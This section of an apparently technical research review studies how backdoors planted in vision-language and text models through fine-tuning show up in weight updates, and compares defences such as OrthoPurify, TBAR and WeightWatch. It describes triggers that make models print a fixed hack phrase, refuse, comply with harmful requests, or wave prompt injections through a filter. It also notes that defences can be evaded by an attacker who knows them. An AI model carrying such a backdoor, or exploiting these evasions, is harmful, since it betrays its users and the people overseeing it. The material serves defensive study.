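Anthropic's probes have the fewest requirements, but they can detect a backdoor only once the model receives a triggered prompt. An auditor checking a model before anyone uses the trigger has no triggered activations to examine and has to work from the weights.

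## Low-rank structure in backdoored weight updates

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can search the weight update $\Delta W$ for a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. How easy the backdoor is to find depends on how many directions it takes up in $\Delta W$ and whether legitimate training also changes the weights along those directions.

### Why fine-tuning updates concentrate

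Before its nonlinearity, a layer computes $y = Wx$. For one token, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, which measures how fast the loss changes with each coordinate of the output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then the outer product $g x^\top$, a matrix of rank one. Plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adds up these matrices over all $N$ tokens in the training run:

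$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i x_i^\top$$

The rank could be as high as $N$ or the width of the matrix, whichever is smaller, but similar examples have similar inputs and errors, so many of the terms are nearly alike. Suppose $x_i = m + \xi_i$ and $g_i = \bar g + \varepsilon_i$, where $\xi_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ are independent random parts that average to zero. The shared part of the sum is $N\bar g m^\top$, while the random parts partly cancel, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt N$. After 10,000 tokens, the shared part is 10,000 times as large as for one token, and the random part only about 100 times as large. Real data contain several kinds of examples, each with its own $m$ and $\bar g$, so a few outer products dominate the sum instead of one.

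Yang and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why the main directions appear early in training. Let $M$ be the average gradient over the data and $E$ the error in estimating it from $T$ steps. The angle $\Theta$ between the top-$k$ subspace of the update and that of $M$ satisfies

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\|E\|}{\sigma_k(M)-\sigma_{k+1}(M)}$$

and $\|E\|$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. If there is a large gap between the $k$-th and the next singular value, a few steps are enough to find the directions. The argument treats the gradients as independent draws, which is reasonable only while the weights are close to where they started. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam and similar optimisers, which most fine-tuning uses, rescale the gradient of every weight separately, so their updates are not exact sums of outer products.

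Triggered examples add their own terms to the weight update. The trigger gives their inputs a common component, and if the attacker always wants the same output, their errors also share a component. We therefore expect a backdoor to add one or a few outer products. Their size is harder to predict, because the error $g$ shrinks towards zero once the model has learned to give the attacker's output. We also can't conclude from this that the new directions are perpendicular to those of the legitimate task.

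### Principal angles between two updates

Yang and colleagues compared backdoored updates with benign ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. It has a vision encoder, a language model, and a two-layer MLP between them called the projector. In the main experiments they trained only the projector, on 3,000 examples, usually with the trigger in 10% of them. On triggered images, the backdoored model wrote "you have been hacked lol", either as its whole answer or somewhere in a normal caption. Every weight in the projector could change, so the training method did not limit the rank of the update.

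Matching the singular vectors of two updates one by one doesn't work well, because vectors with nearly equal singular values can mix or swap places from one training run to the next. Principal angles avoid this problem by comparing whole subspaces. Let the $k$ columns of $V_{\text{bd}}$ be the top right singular vectors of the backdoored update, and let those of $V_{\text{bn}}$ be the same for the benign update. The principal angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ come from another SVD:

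$$V_{\text{bd}}^\top V_{\text{bn}} = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_k)\,Q^\top$$

An angle near 0° means the two subspaces share a direction, and an angle near 90° means one subspace has a direction the other lacks. For example, the planes $\operatorname{span}(e_1, e_2)$ and $\operatorname{span}(e_1, \cos 80^\circ e_2 + \sin 80^\circ e_3)$ have principal angles of 0° and 80°.

With $k = 5$, most of the angles were below 30°, and one was above 70° for each of the six attacks. The singular values were nearly the same with and without the backdoor. Yang and colleagues call this "direction hijacking" because the backdoor seems to redirect part of the update without making it larger or raising its rank.

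The small angles are more surprising than the large one. Two random five-dimensional subspaces of a space with a thousand or more dimensions are almost perpendicular, so any direction that the two training runs don't share will have an angle near 90°, whether it encodes a backdoor or just noise. The comparison also covers only the top five directions from each run. If the backdoor adds a direction that enters the top five, it displaces a benign one and has no match among the other run's five, which would look much the same as hijacking. The researchers had to intervene on the odd direction to find out what it does.

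### Removing the odd directions

The comparison with a true benign update requires a model that a defender wouldn't have. OrthoPurify, the defence that Yang and colleagues built on these observations, replaces it with a brief training run of the defender's own. For each weight matrix, the procedure is:

1. Compute $\Delta W_{\text{bd}}$, the suspect weights minus the original ones, and take its top $k = 10$ right singular vectors, $V_{\text{bd}}$.
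2. Fine-tune the original weights on 64 clean examples for eight gradient steps, and take the top 10 right singular vectors of this small update as the benign reference.
3. Compute the principal angles between the two subspaces.
4. For every angle above 50°, take the matching column of $V_{\text{bd}}P$. These columns form a matrix $D$.
5. Remove these directions from the update:

$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W_{\text{bd}}\,D D^\top$$

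The right singular vectors are directions in the matrix's input space. If $d$ is one of the columns of $D$, then $DD^\top d = d$, so $W_{\text{pur}}\,d = W_{\text{bd}}\,d - \Delta W_{\text{bd}}\,d$, which is the original matrix's output for $d$. The edited layer therefore responds to inputs along $d$ as it originally did, and keeps what it learned about inputs perpendicular to the columns of $D$. NEEDLE's edit instead removes an output direction from the whole matrix, including whatever pretraining had stored there.

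The procedure took 46 seconds on one graphics card. After two gradient steps with batches of eight examples, the odd directions already had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those from a fully trained benign model. Eight clean examples in total were enough to bring the ASR to zero. The clean examples didn't have to come from the attacker's task. The ASR still fell to zero when question-answering data was the reference for a captioning model. However, data from a different source sometimes lowered caption quality by about ten points on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. These models score around 120 on it.

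The choice of $k$ matters more. With $k = 3$, several attacks kept a high ASR, and stopping all of them reliably required $k = 10$. This suggests that the directions the backdoor depends on are often not among the three largest. A defender can't measure the ASR, so Yang and colleagues advise starting at 10 and lowering $k$ only if clean performance suffers.

#### Controls with other directions

Removing any small set of directions might break a backdoor, so Yang and colleagues ran two controls that removed the same number of other directions from the ten-dimensional subspace. One control removed randomly chosen directions, and the other removed those best aligned with the benign reference. Removing the odd directions lowered the ASR to 0% in every case. The table shows the controls' results on LLaVA captioning and the share of the update's squared size that each set of directions accounted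 for.

| Attack | Directions removed | Share of update, odd | Share of update, best aligned | ASR, random (mean) | ASR, best aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 3 | 3.4% | 15.4% | 70.7% | 83.8% |
| Blended | 5 | 5.8% | 26.3% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| WaNet | 4 | 4.5% | 19.4% | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| ISSBA | 6 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 12.9% | 17.3% | 60.0% | 93.4% |
| VLOOD | 7 | 14.9% | 21.1% | 42.7% | 4.5% |

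The odd directions make up only 3% to 15% of the update. Removing the best-aligned directions took out more of the update in every case, so the effect of removing the odd ones doesn't come from removing a larger share of the update. Removing the best-aligned directions also left CIDEr 8 to 16 points lower than removing the odd ones did.

For WaNet and ISSBA, however, removing either set stopped the attack, so those backdoors must need both the odd directions and some that the legitimate task uses. This fits the earlier finding that the odd directions are necessary but produce only a low ASR on their own. Random removal was close to all-or-nothing. The standard deviation over five draws was more than 30 points for every attack, presumably because some draws happened to include much of a direction that the backdoor needs.

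Ordinary fine-tuning also produces some directions that a short reference run lacks, so not all of the odd directions belong to the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues ran OrthoPurify on models they had fine-tuned without any poison, it also found directions above the threshold. Removing them raised LLaVA's captioning score from 125.2 to 133.1 but lowered its accuracy on visual questions from 71.0% to 66.9%. The three to seven directions in the table are therefore an upper limit on how many the researchers needed to remove.

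The edit can also reduce clean performance in backdoored models. It stayed about the same or improved in most settings, but on visual questions, the edit lowered the accuracy of LLaVA backdoored with VLOOD from 70.2% to 61.4%.

#### Beyond the projector

OrthoPurify also worked when the attacker trained more of the model. Yang and colleagues tested it against BadNet and TrojVLM after fine-tuning either the vision encoder and projector together (324 million parameters) or all 7.06 billion parameters of LLaVA. The ASR fell from 100% to 0% each time. For BadVision, which puts the backdoor only in the vision encoder, the ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%. Clean images produce the attacker's output 2.7% of the time in that setting, so little of the attack was left. In an image classifier built on the same kind of encoder, the ASR fell from 95.3% to 0% with no loss of accuracy.

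These results make it unlikely that the pattern depends on the small size of the projector. But the researchers edited every matrix that had changed, so we don't know how many of the matrices in the fully fine-tuned model carried the backdoor, and it could still have been mostly in the projector.

An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can train a backdoor that survives its default settings, although stricter settings removed it in the researchers' tests.

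### Comparison with pruning

Yang and colleagues also adapted Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP, the pruning defences for image classifiers, to the layers that connect the vision encoder to the language model. Qwen3-VL-8B, the second model in the comparison, has more complicated connecting layers than LLaVA. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on captioning, in percent.

| Model | Defence | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | ISSBA | TrojVLM | VLOOD |
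|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 99.4 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 81.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-Pruning | 0.6 | 86.9 | 52.3 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ANP | 74.2 | 86.0 | 81.6 | 8.8 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLP | 59.8 | 51.8 | 26.2 | 2.9 | 50.6 | 1.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OrthoPurify | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | None | 99.8 | 95.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
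| Qwen3-VL | Fine-Pruning | 96.9 | 55.1 | 1.2 | 16.0 | 70.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | ANP | 99.8 | 95.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | CLP | 100.0 | 96.3 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 99.8 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | OrthoPurify | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Fine-Pruning gives inconsistent results. It almost removes BadNet from LLaVA but barely weakens it in Qwen3-VL, and the reverse is true for WaNet. On Qwen3-VL, CLP leaves the ASR above 93% for every attack, and ANP doesn't change it at all. ANP did lower the CIDEr score for TrojVLM from 79.2 to 32.5, so it pruned neurons that captioning depends on but the backdoor doesn't.

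Part of the failure may come from the settings. The researchers gave ANP a perturbation limit of 0.012, while Wu and Wang used 0.4 on ResNet-18. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers used only 128 clean samples to save computation. OrthoPurify's designers, who built it for these models, chose its settings themselves. Still, if a few dedicated neurons in the connecting layers carried the backdoor, we would expect at least one of the pruning methods to find them more consistently.

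The pruning methods left at least 93% of the update's squared size along the odd directions. Fine-Pruning still reduced the ASR to 0.6% in one case, so a defence can disable a backdoor while leaving those directions largely intact. But the backdoor may then be easier to restore. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the defended LLaVA models on new poisoned data, 50 examples were enough to bring back a high ASR after Fine-Pruning or CLP, while the ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify.

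### Subtracting the largest components

*ProjLens* (2026) examines backdoors in the same projector of the same LLaVA model, but without a benign update for comparison. The researchers trained four backdoors into the projector, using full fine-tuning and 10% poisoned data. The backdoors made the model refuse to answer when the image contained faint noise, add a fixed sentence to the caption when it contained a green patch, describe a pink elephant when it contained a certain icon, and comply with harmful requests when it looked like an oil painting. The ASRs were between 82% and 98%.

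They describe the resulting updates as spectrally diffuse. In the projector's second matrix, the largest component accounts for less than half of the variance for the jailbreak and about 20% for the other backdoors. These shares are below the 100% of a rank-one matrix but far above the roughly 0.1% expected in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers. The updates are therefore concentrated, with a long tail of smaller components, as expected from the outer-product argument.

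To test which part matters, they subtracted the $k$ largest components of the update from one matrix at a time, leaving $W_{\text{tuned}} - \sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. They report how well the model then performed its task, not the ASR. These scores appear to be for triggered images, since the refusal model starts at 6% accuracy but has 66.7% on clean images. The last column gives the backdoored model's score on clean images for comparison.

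| Backdoor (score) | Nothing removed | Largest, first matrix | Largest, second matrix | Two largest, first matrix | Two largest, second matrix | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (accuracy) | 6.0% | 20.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Added sentence (CIDEr) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Pink elephant (CIDEr) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Jailbreak (harmless answers) | about 29% | 86.9% | 37.9% | 81.1% | 52.2% | 99.2% |

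Subtracting a single component nearly restores normal behaviour for the refusal and jailbreak backdoors, if it comes from the right matrix. It helps with the pink elephant backdoor, but the captions remain much worse than on clean images. It doesn't help with the added sentence, and in the second matrix it makes the score worse. Removing up to five components gives the same pattern. The paper's description of the backdoors as encoded in a strictly low-rank subspace therefore fits two of the four cases well.

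A return to the original projector doesn't fully explain the jailbreak result, because the model gave harmless answers only 25% of the time before fine-tuning. However, incoherent output might also count as harmless.

The researchers also tested whether the largest components were sufficient for the backdoor by adding them to the projector's original weights from before fine-tuning. For the refusal backdoor, one component per matrix gave an ASR of 0%, and three per matrix gave 75.4%. The highest ASR with a few components was 89.1%, close to the full update's 91.8%. A low-rank part of the update can therefore reproduce almost the whole refusal backdoor, although it may also contain much of what the model learned for the legitimate task.

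#### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies kept different parts of the update, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether a few directions are enough for the attack. Yang and colleagues kept only the odd directions and got a low ASR, whereas *ProjLens* reports that a few components nearly reproduce the attack. The largest components of an update include directions that the legitimate task uses, and Yang and colleagues had discarded those directions. Both results make sense if the backdoor depends on a few odd directions together with a few shared ones.

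The findings on how many directions must be removed are harder to reconcile. Removing one or two of the largest components was enough for the refusal backdoor in *ProjLens*, while OrthoPurify failed on several attacks when restricted to the top three. *ProjLens* may have removed a shared direction that the backdoor also relied on, as happened with WaNet and ISSBA in the control experiment. Alternatively, its backdoors may produce larger components because the triggers, behaviours and datasets differ. Measuring the angle between the components it removed and a benign update on the same data would help decide between these explanations. Removing random components would also be a useful control, since Yang and colleagues found that this sometimes stops an attack by chance.

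#### No sign of dedicated neurons in the projector

*ProjLens* also reports that the refusal backdoor has no "bad neurons". The researchers measured how strongly and how often each hidden neuron of the projector fires, and found almost identical distributions for clean and triggered images. This rules out a large group of neurons that respond only to the trigger, but it is weaker evidence against a small group, because a handful of neurons among thousands would barely change the distributions. Comparing each neuron's activation on the same image with and without the trigger would be a more sensitive test.

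The weight directions could provide another test. The projector's second matrix takes the hidden neurons as inputs, so each odd direction in its input space has one entry per hidden neuron. If a few entries are much larger than the rest, the update resembles B in the four-neuron example. If many are of similar size, it resembles A. Neither study reports these entries.

#### One direction in the output

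The projector's output changes in a simpler way than its weights. For each image, *ProjLens* subtracted the projector's output before fine-tuning from its output afterwards and ran an SVD on the differences for all the image's tokens. The main direction was nearly the same for all images, with or without the trigger. The average cosine similarity between clean and triggered images was at least 0.92 for all four backdoors. For the refusal backdoor, the direction translated into words from the refusal sentence, such as "I", "m" and "given".

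A diffuse weight update can produce such a uniform shift if its inputs share a large component. The researchers think the trigger determines how far the output moves, since tokens with larger input vectors moved further (correlation above 0.95). Clean images move in the same direction, which would explain why the average per-token probability of the refusal sentence on clean images rose from 13% to 51%. But fine-tuning on clean data might also shift all outputs in one direction, so we can't tell how much of the shift belongs to the backdoor without comparing against a projector trained on clean data. The researchers didn't change the length of the input vectors to test whether that activates the backdoor.

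### The trigger as a vector in weight space

Instead of taking the update apart, a defender who knows the trigger can estimate the backdoor's contribution by training the model on it again. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, treat all the weights of a model as one long vector $\theta$. Their method, TBAR, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the backdoored model $\theta_b$ on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's label, which gives $\theta_{b+t}$.
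2. Compute the trigger vector $\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b$.
3. Subtract a multiple of it, $\hat\theta = \theta_b - \alpha\hat\tau_t$, and choose $\alpha$ on a validation set.

The method strengthens the backdoor to find the direction in which moving the weights weakens it. It needs 1,500 to 2,000 triggered examples but not the original weights.

The researchers tested TBAR on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and whose vision encoder is also part of LLaVA. In single-task classifiers with three attacks and three datasets, TBAR lowered the average ASR from at least 91% to at most 2%, and the models kept about 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy. The next table gives the results for CLIP models that the researchers backdoored with 500,000 image-caption pairs. In the last two columns, the defender doesn't know the trigger.

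| Model | Attack | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, trigger unknown | Clean accuracy, trigger unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP | BadNet | 84.5 → 0.4 | 61.7 → 59.3 | 0.3 | 60.3 |
| Smaller CLIP | Blended | 99.7 → 0.1 | 61.4 → 60.5 | 0.9 | 55.6 |
| Smaller CLIP | WaNet | 93.1 → 0.1 | 61.3 → 60.1 | 0.6 | 56.9 |
| Larger CLIP | BadNet | 99.9 → 0.1 | 74.9 → 74.2 | 15.3 | 74.3 |
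| Larger CLIP | Blended | 99.9 → 0.2 | 74.8 → 74.3 | 1.2 | 73.7 |
| Larger CLIP | WaNet | 99.8 → 0.2 | 74.8 → 74.1 | 0.0 | 74.4 |
| Larger CLIP | BadCLIP | 100.0 → 0.1 | 74.8 → 72.7 | – | – |

CleanCLIP is a defence that fine-tunes a model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. After this fine-tuning, BadNet had an attack success rate of 4.1% in the smaller model, but clean accuracy was only 51.4%. In the larger model, BadCLIP still had an attack success rate of 73.6%.

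When the trigger is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues use DECREE to search for a small pattern that makes the model give nearly the same output for any image. They then check which label the pattern produces and train on images with that pattern instead of the real trigger. This works for three attacks, with a larger loss of accuracy in some cases. It doesn't work for BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch specifically for CLIP, because DECREE can't find that backdoor.

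#### What the trigger vector shows

Abdelraheem and colleagues explain the results by weight disentanglement. They treat the total update as the sum of a clean part $\tau_c$ and a trigger part $\tau_t$. The two are disentangled if changing $\tau_t$ affects the model only on triggered images and changing $\tau_c$ affects it only on clean ones. To test this, they used $\alpha\hat\tau_t$ as the trigger part and the rest of the update as the clean part, then scaled each up and down. The model's predictions stayed close to what disentanglement implies over a wide range of scales.

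The vectors also transfer between models. A trigger vector from a CLIP model backdoored on ImageNet lowered the ASR of a BadNet backdoor on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, from 91.2% to 1.0%. The two backdoors had different target labels, so the vector must do more than push predictions away from one label. Transfer worked less well with Blended, where the ASR fell to 5.1% but accuracy also fell, from 74.8% to 62.9%.

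TBAR might remove a backdoor without finding the weight change that created it, as gradient ascent could. If step 1 were a single small gradient step, subtracting the trigger vector would be the same as taking a gradient ascent step, which raises the loss on triggered images. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two rounds of gradient ascent can match TBAR, but further rounds often ruin clean accuracy while TBAR remains stable, so TBAR is the safer procedure. To test whether $\hat\tau_t$ points along the attacker's change, one could compare it with the weight difference between a poisoned model and a clean one trained on the same images.

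TBAR also gives no information about rank, because a single direction in the space of all weights can correspond to matrices of any rank. Update C in the four-neuron example is one such direction, but it has full rank as a matrix.

### Low rank of the update or of the backdoor

Full fine-tuning doesn't produce a strictly low-rank update, at least in LLaVA's projector, where the largest component is often only a fifth of the total. But the update is concentrated enough for its main directions to be recognisable, with or without a backdoor.

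The backdoor itself does seem to depend on a few directions. Disabling it requires removing at most three to seven directions for the six attacks on LLaVA, and one or two for the refusal and jailbreak backdoors in *ProjLens*. But as with neurons, a backdoor can use many more directions than must be removed to disable it. The best evidence on how many it uses is a single case, the refusal backdoor that three components per matrix nearly rebuilt.

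Fixed outputs may also make these backdoors unusually compact. All six attacks on LLaVA produce the same short phrase, so the errors $g$ on triggered examples are very similar. Yang and colleagues also tested a version with three different target phrases, and OrthoPurify removed it too. A backdoor whose output depends on the request, such as one that inserts a flaw suited to the code it is writing, would have more varied errors and might need more directions. The oil-painting jailbreak is the closest example, and subtracting one component from the first matrix substantially weakened it. However, its answers were less varied than they might seem, because they all began with the same words.

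#### Text-only language models

None of these three studies used a text trigger. The fully fine-tuned LLaVA comes closest because its language model's weights could also change, but the trigger was still in the image. The outer-product argument applies to any layer, so updates to text-only models should also be concentrated in a few directions. It is less clear whether a backdoor would stand out from the rest of the update. Attention heads have to carry a text trigger's signal to the place where the model writes its answer, so the backdoor may be spread over small changes in many matrices, with no obviously odd direction among the ten largest in any of them.

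In the most relevant result for full fine-tuning on text, NEEDLE almost completely removed the insult backdoor from fully fine-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen. But NEEDLE takes its directions from activations, so this result doesn't establish the rank of the backdoor's part of $\Delta W$. Researchers could measure this rank by fully fine-tuning a language model twice, once with poisoned examples and once without, and comparing the two updates by their principal angles. They could then remove the directions found only in the poisoned update and measure the attack success rate.

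## Detecting backdoors from weights alone

OrthoPurify, the projection defence described above, doesn't need the trigger, but it can't show whether a model had a backdoor, because it also finds odd directions in clean models. People who screen models for a public repository need to know which ones have backdoors. Users of sites such as Hugging Face share hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and nobody can test each one on every possible trigger. Several groups have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor in the weights.

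### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier that never runs the model. Their adapters have rank 16 and seem to change only one layer, the 21st, where they modify the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). The procedure is:

1. For each matrix, compute the update $\Delta W = BA$ and its 16 singular values.
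2. Compute five statistics: the largest singular value $\sigma_1$, the Frobenius norm (the overall size of the update), the share $E$, the entropy $H$, and the kurtosis of the entries, which is high if a few entries are unusually large. The share and the entropy are

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \qquad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t \sigma_t}$$

3. Standardise the resulting 20 numbers and train a logistic regression to separate benign from poisoned adapters.
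4. Choose a score threshold on a validation set.

$E$ and $H$ measure how concentrated the update is. If all 16 singular values are equal, $E$ is 0.06 and $H$ is 2.77. If only one is non-zero, $E$ is 1 and $H$ is 0.

The researchers did this separately for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and another 50 of each for testing. The benign calibration adapters came from eight datasets, including instructions, mathematics and code. Half of the poisoned adapters respond to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:". The trigger appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples. The classifier labelled every test adapter correctly for all three models.

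The next table shows how well each statistic separates the calibration adapters by itself. The values are AUCs, averaged over the four matrices.

| Statistic | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.651 | 0.639 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.570 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.786 |

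The concentration of an adapter's weight changes is more informative than their size, and the best statistic for detecting backdoors differs between models. Detection in a new model family therefore requires labelled adapters from that family, including poisoned ones.

The test adapters have the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the calibration adapters, so the perfect score shows only that the classifier recognises attacks of a kind it has already seen. The paper's overview of the adapters also lists tasks for the benign group but not for the poisoned one. If the poisoned adapters were trained on a narrower range of data, the classifier may have learned to recognise that data rather than the backdoors. Training every adapter twice, once with poison and once without, would rule this out.

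One experiment does link the spectrum to the backdoor. For the output matrix in Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the largest singular direction into vocabulary words and looked for words beginning with "HACK", which are part of the attacker's output. The first such word had an average rank of 4.75 at 5% poisoning and 9.59 at 3%. At 1% the average was 20.35, where 21 means that no such word was in the top 20. So the largest direction carries part of the backdoor when the trigger is common in the training data, but usually not when it is rare, and the classifier must recognise the 1% adapters by something else.

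Separability also depends on the layer, which an attacker can choose. On a combined measure of separability that runs from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 only 0.07.

### The size of the update

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained every adapter for the same task, turning Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorised instructions into a model's input. A backdoored filter labels injections as benign when the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" precedes them. Lelle trained clean adapters on 546 examples and poisoned ones on the same examples plus a few with the trigger. Ten extra examples had almost no effect, while 25 gave an attack success rate of 100% and left clean accuracy at about 96%.

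These adapters change seven matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 in total. For each matrix $m$, Lelle computed the typical size of an entry in the update, and then the standard deviation of these sizes across the adapter:

$$f_m = \frac{\|B_m A_m\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}}, \qquad s = \mathrm{std}(f_1, \dots, f_{196})$$

In units of $10^{-4}$, $s$ was between 1.024 and 1.052 in four clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 in 30 poisoned ones, so the groups don't overlap. If $s$ had nothing to do with poisoning, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values about once in 46,000 times. Luck is still an unlikely explanation even though Lelle tried 19 statistics and the poisoned adapters share only three random seeds.

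It is less certain that $s$ responds to the backdoor itself. The poisoned examples contradict the rest of the training data, and fitting contradictory labels might require larger updates even without a trigger. Adapters trained with 20 mislabelled examples and no trigger would be a useful control.

Lelle's ranking of the statistics is nearly the reverse of the one in the table. Measures of size had AUCs of up to 1.000, while several measures of how far the largest singular values dominate had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. The entropy of the MLP updates, which also measures concentration, had an AUC of 0.917, so Lelle's conclusion that the backdoor doesn't appear as a dominant direction is slightly too strong. The two studies may disagree because they used different benign adapters. Updates for mathematics and for sentiment classification probably differ in size by much more than a few poisoned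 examples could add. This makes size a poor signal when the tasks vary, but a small increase is noticeable when the task is always the same.

#### Other models and ranks

The best statistic for the first model failed on the next two:

| Model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, standard deviation of sizes | AUC, mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
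| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

On the 7B model, none of the statistics reached an AUC of 0.70, and the best one caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The random seed affected the weights more than the poison did. Poisoning raised $s$ by an average of 0.0053, while the standard deviation among clean adapters was 0.021. On the 1.5B model, the average increase was 0.046 and the standard deviation was 0.011. The 7B adapters trained on three poisoned examples barely had a backdoor, with an ASR of only 6%. But the adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples, which had an ASR of 96%, also overlapped with the clean ones.

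The perfect result on Llama is weak evidence. With three adapters in each group, an irrelevant statistic has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three poisoned adapters highest, so we would expect about one of the 19 statistics to do so by luck. Four did, but they are closely related, so they are not independent evidence.

Thresholds also depend on the adapter's rank. The threshold set on rank-16 adapters flagged nothing at rank 8 and everything at rank 32, including the clean adapters. This is easy to fix because adapter files include their rank, but the defender has to train another set of clean adapters.

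#### Patching the MLP layers

Lelle also used activation patching to find where the backdoor acts in the 1.5B model. In this model, the gate and up matrices compute the activations of the MLP neurons, and the down matrix writes the result to the residual stream. Lelle ran a clean and a poisoned adapter on the same 30 injections with the trigger and copied the clean adapter's outputs into the poisoned one, one type of matrix and four neighbouring layers at a time.

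Without patching, the ASR on these prompts was 73%. Patching the down matrices in layers 18 to 21 reduced it to 3%, and patching the gate matrices in layers 17 to 20 reduced it to 10%. Patching the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. Poisoning had enlarged the gate updates more than the down updates, so the matrices whose updates grow most don't necessarily have the largest effect.

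This suggests that the backdoor needs the middle and later MLP layers. However, the clean adapter's outputs on an injection presumably contain evidence that the input is an injection, so copying them in could outweigh the backdoor without disabling it. The experiment also used only one pair of adapters and left out the other attention matrices. As with Gaperon's last MLP layer, patching whole layers doesn't show whether any neurons are dedicated to the backdoor.

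### Flagging inputs instead of models

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, don't try to decide whether a model has a backdoor. Their method, WeightWatch, takes directions from the weight update and uses them to catch triggered inputs while the model is running:

1. Compute $\Delta W$ for each layer's attention output matrix and MLP down matrix, and take the 20 left singular vectors $u_i$ with the largest singular values. These are the output directions that fine-tuning changed most.
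2. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each $u_i$, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activation at any token.
3. Flag a new input if the cosine similarity at any token falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

This method requires the original weights but neither the trigger nor any poisoned examples. With $t$ directions and $n$ inputs from the same source, the probability that the newest input causes a false alarm is at most $2t/n$. Along each direction, the newest input is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. WeightWatch leaves out the last three layers, which gives 1,160 directions for a 32-layer model. After 50,000 conversations, roughly the number in the experiments, the bound is 4.6%. The measured rates were lower, probably because many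 directions react to the same unusual inputs.

The researchers tested models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present:

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | BadNets | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Two strings, both required | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Several alternative strings | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
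| LoRA | Sleeper | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | VPI | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | BadNets | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two strings, both required | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Several alternative strings | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | BadNets | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the LoRA result was weak because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations and had already widened the normal range. They trained another model with three made-up strings as triggers. The share flagged before the reply rose to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.7%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

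The fully fine-tuned models were an easy test in one respect, because half of their 1,252 training examples contained the trigger, so the trigger unsurprisingly shaped the largest directions. Data quality also mattered. With an earlier, noisier training set, WeightWatch had flagged, by the end of the reply, only 56% of the attacks that require two strings.

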